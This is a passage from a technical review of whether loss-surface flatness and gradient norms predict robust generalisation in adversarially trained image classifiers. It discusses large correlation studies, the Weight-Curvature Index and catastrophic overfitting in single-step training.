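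Feng and Paudice also worked at a very different scale. They trained networks of fewer than a million weights on 1,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes, and limited attacks to changes of only 2/255 to 4/255 per pixel. They chose weak attacks because they wanted to compare sharpness in the two kinds of training, not to reach high robust accuracy. Their result is evidence against the idea that long adversarial training must end in a sharp region, but it does not show whether the less sharp networks do better on new images.

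### Flatness under stronger attacks

Distributed training provides a further comparison, in which the relation between flatness and robustness depends on the attack limit. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) compares three ways for a group of computers, or agents, to train together:

- In centralised training, all agents share one set of weights and average their gradients at every step.
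- In diffusion, each agent keeps its own weights, takes a step on its own data, and then averages its weights with those of its neighbours.
- In consensus, each agent first averages its weights with its neighbours' and then applies a gradient computed at its old weights.

The theory behind the comparison concerns how quickly training leaves a narrow minimum. Suppose all agents start near the same minimum of the robust loss. After $n$ steps with learning rate $\mu$ and local batch size $B$, the average robust loss has risen above the minimum by

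$$\frac{\mu}{B}\,e(n)$$

in centralised training, where $e(n)$ depends on the curvature and the gradient noise. The two decentralised methods add a term $\mu^2f(n)$, which comes from the differences between the agents' data. They are therefore more likely to escape from a sharp minimum and end up in a flatter one. The extra term only matters when $B$ is large enough to make the first term small. The proof also requires the attack limit to be tiny, at most of the order of $\mu^2$.

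The main experiments used 16 agents, each with a local batch of 128, so a centralised step averaged over 2,048 images. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 3/255, the decentralised methods gave flatter networks and higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255 the order of flatness could reverse, and diffusion gave noticeably sharper networks than centralised training, but the decentralised networks were still more robust. CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

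So flatter networks do not always stay more robust when the attack gets stronger. The paper attributes the result at 8/255 to optimisation, because centralised training ended with a clearly higher training error there. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the centralised network's flatter surface did not make up for its worse fit to the training images. By contrast, consensus was slightly flatter than diffusion and generally slightly more robust, even though diffusion fitted the training data better.

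This evidence is limited because the paper judges flatness by eye, from plots of the robust loss along random directions, and gives no number to correlate with accuracy. Robust accuracy was also below the usual level of about 51% for CIFAR-10, because large batches make adversarial training harder. In networks that fit their training data poorly, differences in fit may outweigh any effect of flatness, but they might not in networks trained with smaller batches.

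## Correlations across more than a thousand trained networks

Stutz and colleagues compared about 70 networks, and in a sample that small the result can depend heavily on the choice of training methods. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, used 1,344 networks to test which measures predict the robust generalisation gap. Most measures of flatness predicted it poorly. Average-case flatness even correlated with the gap in the opposite direction to the one expected, as sharper networks in this pool tended to have smaller gaps. The method comes from earlier studies of ordinary training, where flatness predicted generalisation well at first but less well as the tests became harder.

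### Large studies of ordinary training

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 measures that might explain generalisation. They varied common training settings systematically, checked whether each measure changed with the generalisation gap when only one setting changed, and averaged the results. Some measures surprisingly failed, and others looked promising. According to *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025), a PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did best.

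Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's results across settings. A measure that is right in nine settings and always wrong in the tenth gets a good average, but it can hardly explain generalisation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes, then tested whether each of 24 measures put the two generalisation errors in the right order across more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Judged by its worst setting, no measure did better than chance, and each was wrong every time under at least one kind of change. All the measures had difficulty predicting the effects of changes in width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures were right for a large share of them.

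*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) concludes that even sharpness measures that cancel the effect of rescaling are poor indicators of generalisation for modern networks. The correlation was clearly positive in some narrow settings, for example among ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with a particular combination of data augmentations. It disappeared when all the networks were compared together, and it was much weaker for vision transformers, even within groups that shared an augmentation setting.

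Zhang and colleagues responded with a new measure. For one layer of the network, they divide each eigenvalue of the Hessian by the sum of them all, which gives numbers $p_i$ that add up to 1. Rényi sharpness is then

$$-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha},$$

which is high when a few directions hold most of the curvature. With $\alpha=0.5$, four equal eigenvalues give −1.39, while the eigenvalues 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.50. The overall level of curvature cancels out, so four eigenvalues of 100 count as exactly as flat as four eigenvalues of 1. This makes the measure immune to rescaling a layer, but it also means that it no longer measures how much the loss rises when the weights change.

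They report that the new measure has a strong and consistent rank correlation with the gap between training and test loss. Their tests covered two ResNets and a small vision transformer, with different learning rates, optimisers and weight decay. However, they plotted each result at the value of $\alpha$ that gave the highest correlation, which favours the new measure. They also tuned the two SAM-style measures they compared it with to some extent, by searching over 13 neighbourhood sizes. In 89% of 1,630 cases the best $\alpha$ was the one they would have expected from the shape of the layer's spectrum, so the choice is not arbitrary. But a convincing test would have to fix $\alpha$ in advance and, for the present question, use adversarially trained networks.

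### The 1,344 networks and what Kim and colleagues measured

All the networks in the adversarial study classify CIFAR-10 images, with an attack limit of 8/255. Kim and colleagues varied eight settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18 and two wide ResNets, WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10 |
| Training method | Ordinary, plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1, 10 |
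| Optimiser | SGD, AWP |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Data augmentation | No, yes |
| Extra training data | No, yes |
| Early stopping | No, yes |

MART, another variant of adversarial training, also works on the margin between class probabilities. Ordinary training involves no attack, so the number of steps does not apply. That leaves $3\times7\times64=1{,}344$ combinations, which matches the total and implies that 192 of the networks, one in seven, had no adversarial training.

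The robust generalisation gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none classified more than 65% of attacked test images correctly. Kim and colleagues estimated these accuracies with ten-step PGD.

They computed all their measures on the full set of training images, on the grounds that a theory of generalisation should predict the gap from training data. So their gradient norms do not test the claim about held-out gradients directly. For most measures that depend on images they report one value for clean images and another for attacked ones. Three kinds of flatness matter most here:

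- Estimated sharpness is a worst-case measure. It takes a single loss-raising step of length 0.1 in weight space and records how much the loss goes up. To first order this rise is 0.1 times the gradient norm, so the measure is partly a gradient norm under another name. A second version scales the step to the size of each weight.
- Average-case flatness follows the definition and settings of Stutz and colleagues.
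- PAC-Bayes flatness depends on classification error instead of loss. It is $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the largest noise level at which random weight changes raise the error by less than ten percentage points.

The formula for PAC-Bayes flatness gives a high value to a sharp minimum, where the network tolerates little noise. Kim and colleagues describe the measure the opposite way, but their own plot agrees with the formula, since networks without robustness have very low values on attacked images. Such a network already misclassifies nearly all of these images, so noise can hardly add another ten points of error, which makes the tolerated $\sigma$ large and $1/\sigma$ small.

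### Counting pairs, and Simpson's paradox

Kendall's tau comes from counting pairs of networks. Take four networks with robust gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points and sharpness values of 1, 3, 2 and 4. They form six pairs. In five pairs the network with the larger gap is also the sharper one, and in the remaining pair it is the flatter one. Tau is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

$$\tau=\frac{5-1}{6}\approx0.67 .$$

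If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of −0.36 means that the sharper network has the larger gap in 32% of pairs.

A single tau for a mixed pool of networks can mislead because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose three networks trained without extra data have sharpness values of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 40, 45 and 50 points. Three others, trained with extra data, have sharpness values of 4, 5 and 6 and gaps of 10, 15 and 20 points. Tau is 1 within each group, but across all six networks, six pairs agree and nine disagree, so tau is −0.2.

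Something similar happens with the size of the weights. Kim and colleagues multiplied the norms of all the layers and took the logarithm, which gave values of about 50 to 100 for the ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for the WRN-28-10. This difference in scale hides half of the correlation with the robust gap when the architectures are pooled. Tau is 0.18 in the whole pool but averages 0.37 within a single architecture, with a standard deviation of only 0.03.

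Jiang and colleagues deal with the problem by varying one setting while keeping all the others fixed, computing tau for each such small group, and averaging the results. Kim and colleagues instead fix one setting, compute tau over all the networks that share its value, and average over the possible values. They prefer this because the first method gave very large spreads in their pool, often between 0.4 and 1.0.

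Some of that spread arises because the number of attack steps has only two values. Each small group therefore contains a single pair of networks, and its tau must be 1 or −1. For the weight-gradient norm on clean images, the study reports an average tau of 0.50, which implies a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.50^2}\approx0.87$. The reported value is 0.86. A large spread here is not evidence that the measure is less reliable than its average indicates.

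Fixing one setting leaves the other seven free to vary, so it removes only one possible source of the paradox at a time. The small spreads that result can also be falsely reassuring. For average-case flatness with the architecture fixed, tau is −0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.01, but that is the spread of only three values, one per architecture, and all three could share the same bias.

### The correlations with the robust gap

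The next table gives tau for all 1,344 networks and the average tau among networks with a similar loss on attacked training images. A positive value means networks with more of the quantity tend to have a larger robust gap. The hypothesis therefore predicts positive values in every row except the last.

| Measure | Training images | A high value means | All networks | Similar attacked training loss |
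|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated sharpness | Clean | Sharper | −0.07 | −0.12 ± 0.19 |
| Estimated sharpness | Attacked | Sharper | −0.22 | 0.05 ± 0.19 |
| Estimated sharpness, scaled step | Clean | Sharper | 0.04 | −0.13 ± 0.17 |
| Average-case flatness | Attacked | Sharper | −0.36 | −0.12 ± 0.17 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | Clean | Sharper | 0.05 | −0.25 ± 0.21 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | Attacked | Sharper | 0.59 | −0.19 ± 0.20 |
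| Weight-gradient norm | Clean | Larger gradient | 0.07 | −0.06 ± 0.17 |
| Weight-gradient norm | Attacked | Larger gradient | −0.32 | 0.13 ± 0.16 |
| Input-gradient norm | Clean | Larger gradient | −0.42 | −0.35 ± 0.16 |
| Input-gradient norm | Attacked | Larger gradient | −0.34 | −0.12 ± 0.14 |
| Cross-entropy loss | Attacked | Worse fit | −0.78 | −0.12 |

Among all networks, estimated sharpness on clean images is almost unrelated to the gap, and scaling the step to the weights makes little difference. Average-case flatness correlates moderately with the gap, but with the wrong sign. Stutz and colleagues reported a tau of 0.68 between the same kind of measure and the robust gap. They computed the measure on test images, and all their methods were forms of adversarial training, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But the relation does not hold in general, because its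 sign differs between the two pools of networks.

The only strong result in favour of flatness is the tau of 0.59 for the PAC-Bayes measure on attacked images. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the contrast between robust and non-robust networks. The non-robust ones have both a low value of this measure and a gap close to zero. When they excluded networks whose training loss on attacked images was above 1.5, tau fell to 0.26.

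The average correlation also weakens when the training method is fixed, from 0.59 to 0.45 ± 0.16 for PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images and from −0.36 to −0.24 ± 0.21 for average-case flatness. The correlation for the input-gradient norm on clean images stays about the same at −0.45, but its spread of 0.28 is large for a set of four methods. Boundary thickness, which measures how gradually the network's confidence changes between an image and its adversarial version, is almost uncorrelated with the gap in the whole pool (tau of −0.02). It is strongly related to the gap among networks from plain adversarial training, the only kind on which its inventors had tested it.

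### Comparing networks with a similar training loss

The attacked training loss (−0.78) and the closely related probability margin (0.79) are by far the best predictors of the gap. Neither is very informative, because the training error is part of the gap. Networks that fit their attacked training images well tend to have large gaps, whatever the shape of the loss surface.

Kim and colleagues removed most of this effect by sorting the networks into bins 0.1 wide by attacked training loss and computing tau within each bin. This reduced tau for the loss itself to −0.12. Networks in the same bin should also have similar training errors, so any difference between their gaps must come mostly from held-out error. The within-bin comparison is therefore relevant to the error claim as well as the gap claim.

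Under this condition the support for flatness disappears. The correlation for PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images falls from 0.59 to −0.19, while the one for average-case flatness weakens from −0.36 to −0.12. Every flatness measure in the study averages within 0.25 of zero. Most of the averages are slightly negative, which would favour sharper networks, but with standard deviations around 0.2 the sign will often differ between bins. The weight-gradient norm predicts generalisation no better than the flatness measures do.

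The norm of the input gradient on clean images has the strongest remaining correlation, at −0.35 ± 0.16. Its sign is again the opposite of that expected under the hypothesis. In about two thirds of pairs with a similar training loss, the network with the *larger* input gradient has the smaller gap. The relation is real but modest, and it nearly disappears on attacked images.

Among networks with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5, estimated sharpness has a clear negative correlation with the gap if training ran to the end, and almost none with early stopping. The average over the two groups is −0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.27, which places one group near zero and the other between −0.5 and −0.6. So among networks trained to the end, those with the flattest loss around clean training images tended to have the largest gaps. Overfitting plausibly causes both, since it makes a network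 very confident on its training images, which flattens the loss there. Kim and colleagues connect the result with a finding in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that flatter solutions from ordinary training did worse on data from a different distribution.

### Robust accuracy instead of the gap

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with robust accuracy on test images as the target. A positive tau now means that networks with higher values of a measure tend to be more robust, and the hypothesis predicts a negative tau for all five measures in this table.

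| Measure, on training images | Tau with robust gap | Tau with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness, attacked | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, attacked | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Estimated sharpness, clean | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Weight-gradient norm, clean | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Input-gradient norm, clean | −0.42 | −0.17 |

The two best-known measures of flatness correlate in opposite directions with both the gap and robust accuracy. By the average-case measure, sharper networks have a smaller gap but lower robust accuracy, which contradicts the gap claim and supports the error claim. By the PAC-Bayes measure, sharper networks have a larger gap and higher robust accuracy, which supports the gap claim but not the error claim. The networks without robustness can produce both patterns, because they combine low robust accuracy with a small gap.

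The input-gradient norm is a less useful guide here too. Networks with larger input gradients tend to have smaller generalisation gaps, but in the pool as a whole they also tend to have slightly lower robust accuracy.

Linear regression gives a further view of the same split. Kim and colleagues restricted themselves to networks with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5 and predicted the target from that loss plus one other measure. Their results include R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for:

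| Added measure | R² for the gap | R² for robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Input-gradient norm, clean | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Estimated sharpness, clean | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Weight-gradient norm, clean | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, attacked | 0.89 | 0.48 |

Adding a measure to such a regression cannot lower R², and the least useful measures gave an R² of 0.86 for the gap and 0.04 for accuracy. Training loss alone therefore explains at most 86% of the variation in the gap and at most 4% of the variation in accuracy. This difference shows how much the gap depends on fitting the training set.

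Some flatness measures do add a good deal of information about accuracy. This is the study's best evidence that flatness is related to robustness, though the direction is unclear because the published results don't include the signs of these coefficients. The slightly negative correlations within the loss bins suggest that, at a given training loss, sharper networks are if anything more robust. The relation between training loss and robustness is also curved. Robust accuracy was high at attacked training losses between 0.5 and 1.0 and fell at lower losses. A straight line can't fit this curve, and a measure that changes with overfitting could partly correct the fit without providing any evidence about flatness itself.

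Combining measures predicts the gap better than relying on one. In five-fold cross-validation, the attacked training loss alone ranked the gaps with a tau of 0.72. Adding the input-gradient norm raised tau to 0.77, and adding PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images raised it to 0.81. Using every measure in the study gave 0.82. Flatness therefore adds a little to the prediction once the loss and the input gradient are known. The spread between folds was 0.07 to 0.13, as large as the improvements.

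### Published networks and the limits of the study

Kim and colleagues also computed the measures for more than 100 networks from RobustBench, trained by many teams on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some of these are vision transformers, and some were trained with artificially generated images. The measures based on loss and margin again correlated strongly with the robust gap on all three datasets, and so did the input-gradient norm. In their discussion, they do not mention any flatness measure among those that correlated strongly. They plot the correlations for flatness and gradients but do not list the values.

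Pooling architectures also hides a correlation here, an example of Simpson's paradox. Across the CIFAR-100 networks, the path norm, a measure of weight size taken over all paths through the network, had a tau of 0.09 with the gap. Within a single architecture, the average tau was 0.55 ± 0.05. RobustBench does not record every training setting, such as whether a team used early stopping, so most other settings cannot be checked this way.

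The paper lists three limitations: it concentrates on ResNets, CIFAR-10, and PGD attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. AutoAttack would have been more reliable, but running it on all the networks would have taken an estimated year or more on six graphics processors. On 30 networks from RobustBench, the gaps measured with the two attacks were almost proportional to each other, with two exceptions. The choice of attack therefore probably does not explain the weak results for flatness, although this check covers networks that had already done well enough to appear on a public leaderboard.

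### The Weight-Curvature Index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, took these weak correlations as a reason to look for a better measure. Their index combines weight size and curvature in each layer $k$ and adds up the layers:

$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\;\mathrm{tr}\,H_k},$$

where $\|W_k\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and $H_k$ is the Hessian for that layer. Rescaling one layer against the next leaves the index unchanged.

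The formula comes from the PAC-Bayes argument. Noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$ in a layer contributes two terms to the bound, one for complexity and one for flatness:

$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2}+\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_k ,$$

with $\lambda$ a positive constant. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, and its value there is $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ times the layer's contribution to the index.

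To get from there to the robust gap, Xu and Zhang leave out another term, the difference in held-out loss between the trained network and its noisy copies. They argue that this term moves together with the flatness term. Leaving it out is harmless if noise does not lower the held-out loss on average, which is also the assumption behind SAM. They also approximate the loss surface to second order at a minimum, but robust overfitting begins while the training loss is still falling, before the network has reached a minimum.

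Xu and Zhang's experiments are small. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and plotted the index next to the robust gap. The curves follow a similar trend, especially during robust overfitting. They saw the same trend on the two CIFAR datasets with regularisation and data augmentation. They call the correlation strong but report no coefficient, and curves from single runs are weak evidence. The result is also less certain because they describe the gap in their appendix as the difference between standard and robust error, which is not the robust generalisation gap.

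They also used the index to control the learning rate. Training runs at a rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs and then at 0.01, and from that point the algorithm adjusts the rate whenever the index exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Learning-rate schedule | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, as in Rice and colleagues | 53.04% | 46.35% |
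| Cyclic | 52.02% | 50.85% |
| Controlled by the index | 53.80% | 52.98% |

The method nearly eliminates robust overfitting, but its best epoch is only 0.76 points better than early stopping on the fixed schedule. Every threshold from 10 to 100 worked about equally well, so the exact value of the index doesn't seem to matter much. The plots show the learning rate decaying during training, and a low enough rate almost freezes the weights. The procedure may therefore work mainly as an automatic form of early stopping.

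No replication seems to have been published so far, nor any test of the index on a large and varied pool of networks like that of Kim and colleagues. Such a test would take a lot of computing time. Xu and Zhang report that computing the index raised training time on CIFAR-10 from 108 to 699 seconds on four high-end graphics processors. They also saw large fluctuations in the index during training that they could not explain.

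## Gradient norms on training and held-out data

Kim and colleagues measured gradients on training images, but training pushes those gradients towards zero. The gradient on held-out images looks more promising, but its size depends on both the curvature and the distance to the held-out minimum, so it cannot separate the two. No published study seems to have measured held-out weight gradients across a broad set of adversarially trained networks. The nearest evidence concerns input gradients, test sets that differ from the training data, and a sudden failure of the forms of adversarial training that use less compute.

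### How a held-out gradient relates to held-out loss

In the shifted-curve picture, the held-out loss is a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, and training stops at a distance $d$ from its minimum. The held-out gradient is then $g=\lambda d$, and the excess loss, meaning the held-out loss above its lowest nearby value, is $\tfrac12\lambda d^2$. Eliminating $d$ gives

$$\text{excess loss}=\frac{g^2}{2\lambda}.$$

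Three cases show how the quantities can come apart:

| Curvature | Distance | Held-out gradient | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |

An excess loss of 0.5 can occur with a gradient of 1 or 10. With a gradient of 1, the excess loss is a hundred times larger in the flat valley than in the sharp one, because the weights must be much further from the bottom of a flat valley to produce the same gradient. So a flat minimum and a small held-out gradient, the two supposed signs of good generalisation, can lead to opposite conclusions.

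The held-out gradient norm and the excess loss rank networks in the same order if all the networks are about equally far from their held-out minima, since both then grow with the curvature. If the curvature is the same everywhere, the gradient norm still ranks the networks correctly, but flatness doesn't distinguish them. The two rankings can differ when flatter networks are also further from their minima.

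With many weights, the formula becomes $\tfrac12 g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is now the gradient vector and $H$ is the Hessian of the held-out loss. Two networks can have the same curvature and the same gradient norm but different excess losses. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a gradient of length 1 gives an excess loss of 0.005 when it points along the steep direction and 0.5 when it points along the flat one.

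Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization*, avoid the ambiguity by fixing the distance and looking for the largest training gradient within a radius $\rho$ of the weights. Around a minimum where the loss is quadratic, this gradient has norm $\rho\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The largest rise in loss within the same radius is $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, so either measure gives $\lambda_{\max}$. The two give different information only where the quadratic approximation fails, for instance when the neighbourhood contains several minima. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for ordinary training, and a gradient search on training data does not show where the held-out minimum is.

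The gradients of single training images are informative even at an exact training minimum, where they cancel out. Suppose that each of $n$ training images has its own parabola with curvature $\lambda$, and that the lowest points of these parabolas scatter around a common value. Let $C$ be the variance of the per-image gradients. The training minimum then typically misses the held-out minimum by $\sqrt{C/n}/\lambda$, so that

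$$\text{held-out gradient}\approx\sqrt{C/n},\qquad \text{excess loss}\approx\frac{C}{2\lambda n}.$$

The excess loss depends on the curvature but the held-out gradient does not, so two networks with equally scattered gradients will have held-out gradients of about the same size, even though the flatter network has the larger excess loss. This calculation assumes far more images than weights, which is not true of deep networks, so it only shows that the disagreement can arise without unusual values.

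A network can have zero excess loss and zero gradient on held-out data and still do badly, because the held-out loss is high even at its minimum.

### Input gradients in ordinary training

The clearest early evidence for preferring held-out data comes from input gradients. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato trained VGGNet on CIFAR-10, NIN and DenseNet on CIFAR-100, and a smaller DenseNet on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. They used batches of 64 and 4,096, and compared plain training against weight decay, a one-step form of adversarial training, and a penalty on spectral norms. They tracked the norm of the input gradient on clean images throughout each run.

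Only the norm on test images followed the generalisation gap throughout. The norm on training images did not follow it for VGGNet and NIN, nor for DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where the norm gradually fell while the gap widened. As a network fits its training images more closely, it has less loss left to change on them, so a small training gradient may simply reflect a close fit.

Yoshida and Miyato plot these relations over the course of training but give no correlation coefficients. The gap and the test gradient both drift upwards during training, so this evidence has the same weakness as the sharpness curves from a single run by Stutz and colleagues.

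Yoshida and Miyato also computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue for DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, large batches gave larger eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues would predict. But the regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than the unregularised ones and generalised better, and the spectral-norm penalty produced the largest eigenvalues and the best generalisation. Yoshida and Miyato suggest that this is because a small change matters more to small weights. That fits the rescaling argument, in which halving all the weights can quadruple the curvature without changing any prediction. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using the raw eigenvalue to predict generalisation than against a link between flatness and generalisation.

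These results are old and concern clean images, but the input gradients of Li and Li's adversarially trained ResNet differed between training and test images in the same way. Measuring input gradients on held-out data instead of training data can therefore reverse the conclusion.

### Predicting accuracy on shifted test data

Later work has tried to predict accuracy from weight gradients when the test data differ from the training data and have no labels. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, take a trained network and compute the gradient of its last layer on a new set of images. As the label for each image, they use the network's own prediction when its probability is above 0.5 and a random label otherwise. They use the norm of the gradient as a score to estimate accuracy.

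For CIFAR-10, they computed this score on test images with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and checked how well a straight line fits the relationship between the score and accuracy. The next table gives the share of the variation in accuracy that each score explains, averaged over three architectures. The middle column shows the results for a simpler score, the network's average confidence in its predictions.

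| Dataset | Average confidence | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.916 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Entity-30 (a regrouped ImageNet) | 0.781 | 0.959 |
| Office-31 | 0.493 | 0.608 |

The gradient norm does well on most of the eleven benchmarks, though on ImageNet it hardly improves on confidence. It is weakest on Office-31, which contains photographs from three sources. Training on one source and testing on another gives only six points, so the estimate is very noisy. The result also depends on the confidence threshold. With a ResNet-18, the explained share on Office-31 was 0.685 at a threshold of 0.4 and 0.114 at 0.8, while on corrupted CIFAR-10 it stayed between 0.959 and 0.972 for all thresholds.

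Xie and colleagues motivate the score with a linear model that predicts $cx$. Let $v$ be the variance of $x$, $\theta_s$ the true slope in the training data and $\theta_t$ the true slope in the new data. With correct labels, the gradient on the new data would be $v(c-\theta_t)$ and the excess loss $\tfrac12v(c-\theta_t)^2$, which is the parabola above with curvature $v$. With labels generated from the old slope, the gradient is instead

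$$v(c-\theta_s)=v\big[(c-\theta_t)+(\theta_t-\theta_s)\big].$$

They interpret the two terms on the right as the distance from the best model for the new data and the difference between the two datasets. But $\theta_t$ cancels, so a model that has learned the old slope perfectly has a gradient of zero, no matter how much the relation has changed. The example therefore explains why a gradient with true labels would be useful, but not why their score works.

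A more likely explanation is that the score measures how unsure the network is. If $p$ is the probability of the assigned label and $h$ is the feature vector, the last-layer gradient for one image has length between $(1-p)\|h\|$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)\|h\|$. Corrupted images make the network less sure, so the score goes up as accuracy goes down.

An attack could easily break this link. Walter and colleagues observed that an undefended network is often confident in the wrong class when it is shown attacked images. The method would use that wrong class as the label, find a small gradient and predict high accuracy. Xie and colleagues tested ordinary networks without attacks, so this remains a prediction.

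They also keep the network fixed and vary the test set, whereas the gradient claim is about different networks on the same test set. Networks differ in curvature, weight size and confidence, all of which can change the gradient.

### The missing test for adversarial training

A direct test would compare weight-gradient norms with robust error across a large and varied set of adversarially trained networks, running a fresh attack on the same held-out images for each network. It would also have to check whether the norm still predicts robust error among networks with similar held-out robust loss. Measuring curvature on the same images would also be useful, since the gradient alone does not determine the excess in the quadratic formula.

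The study of a thousand networks by Kim and colleagues comes closest in scale, but it used training images. Work on single-step adversarial training also used the training set, tracking per-example weight gradients on attacked images during a much more severe failure than robust overfitting.

### The collapse of single-step training

Ten attack steps per update make adversarial training expensive. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes just one large step,

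$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(f(x;w),y),$$

usually from a random starting point. Training with FGSM can work for many epochs and then fail abruptly. Within about one epoch, accuracy under PGD drops to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, studied a CIFAR-10 run in which a ResNet-18's robustness collapsed in the 64th epoch. Throughout the run, they tracked one fixed batch of 256 attacked training images, averaging the norms of each image's weight gradient rather than taking the norm of the average gradient. This average was almost constant before the collapse, then rose sharply when it happened. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 just before the 64th epoch delayed both the rise and the loss of robustness but prevented neither.

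To keep the gradients under control, they restricted where the weights could go. They saved the weights twice per epoch before the collapse, extracted the 80 main directions along which the weights had moved, and trained again from the start using only those directions. The accuracies in this table are for CIFAR-10, with robustness measured under 50-step PGD:

| Training | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, end |
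|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 39.95% | 0.00% | 89.93% |
| Single-step, restricted | 48.22% | 47.88% | 82.74% |
| Ten-step | 50.79% | 42.51% | 82.92% |
| Ten-step, restricted | 52.48% | 52.01% | 80.47% |

The restriction prevents the collapse and nearly removes robust overfitting in ten-step training. Li and colleagues also saw the per-example gradients jump when robust overfitting began, and concluded that it is closely related to the collapse.

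The experiment doesn't show that large gradients cause either failure, because training in 80 directions instead of about 11 million also limits how much the network can memorise. The directions also come from a period before overfitting, so the method has a kind of early stopping built in. Under AutoAttack, the restricted ten-step network scores 48.37%, compared with 47.29% for ordinary early stopping.

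The jump also appears in input gradients. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) describes an FGSM run in which their norm rose about sixfold in the 11th epoch, when the collapse occurred. But FGSM uses only the sign of the input gradient, so a gradient six times as long in the same direction produces the same attack, and whether one step is enough depends on the direction.

For this reason, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tracked the direction of the input gradient in *SORA*. They computed the gradient before and after the attack step and took the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the direction has not changed. For small steps, the cosine falls further below 1 the more the loss curves along the attack, though curvature that changes only the gradient's length has no effect on it. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50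 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. The cosine is a useful warning signal, but it measures how the loss changes with the image, not how flat the minimum is in weight space.

After the collapse, one of their networks trained at 8/255 could be accurate against an FGSM step of 6/255 but not against a smaller step of 2/255 in the same direction. It had learned to lower the loss near the points the training attack usually reached, but not between those points and the clean input.

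### Why the collapse is not robust overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, the training attack stops finding the worst perturbations, so a falling training loss no longer shows that the network is robust on the training images. According to Teymourian and colleagues, earlier work found that this loss of robustness affects all data points, not just a few. If training and test images are equally vulnerable to PGD, the robust generalisation gap is close to zero even though the network has lost all its robustness.

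In robust overfitting, by contrast, the training attack still works and the gap widens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows the decline in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four attack limits. The decline is much smaller at 2/255 than at larger limits, and even at those, accuracy falls gradually rather than dropping to zero.

A jump in the gradient norm during the collapse is therefore evidence that the attack has failed. It may be of little use in predicting which of two networks, both trained against a working attack, will be more robust on new images. The jump that Li and colleagues saw in ten-step training is more relevant to that question, but it comes from one batch of training images in a single kind of network. It suggests that the network's outputs had become more sensitive to the weights, because the gradients grew while the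 network was, on the whole, fitting the training images better. This agrees with the rise in sharpness that Stutz and colleagues found.

### Penalising input gradients

If small input gradients make a network robust, training could penalise their norm directly. The robust loss includes this norm to first order, so the penalty should give some of the robustness of adversarial training without generating any attacks.

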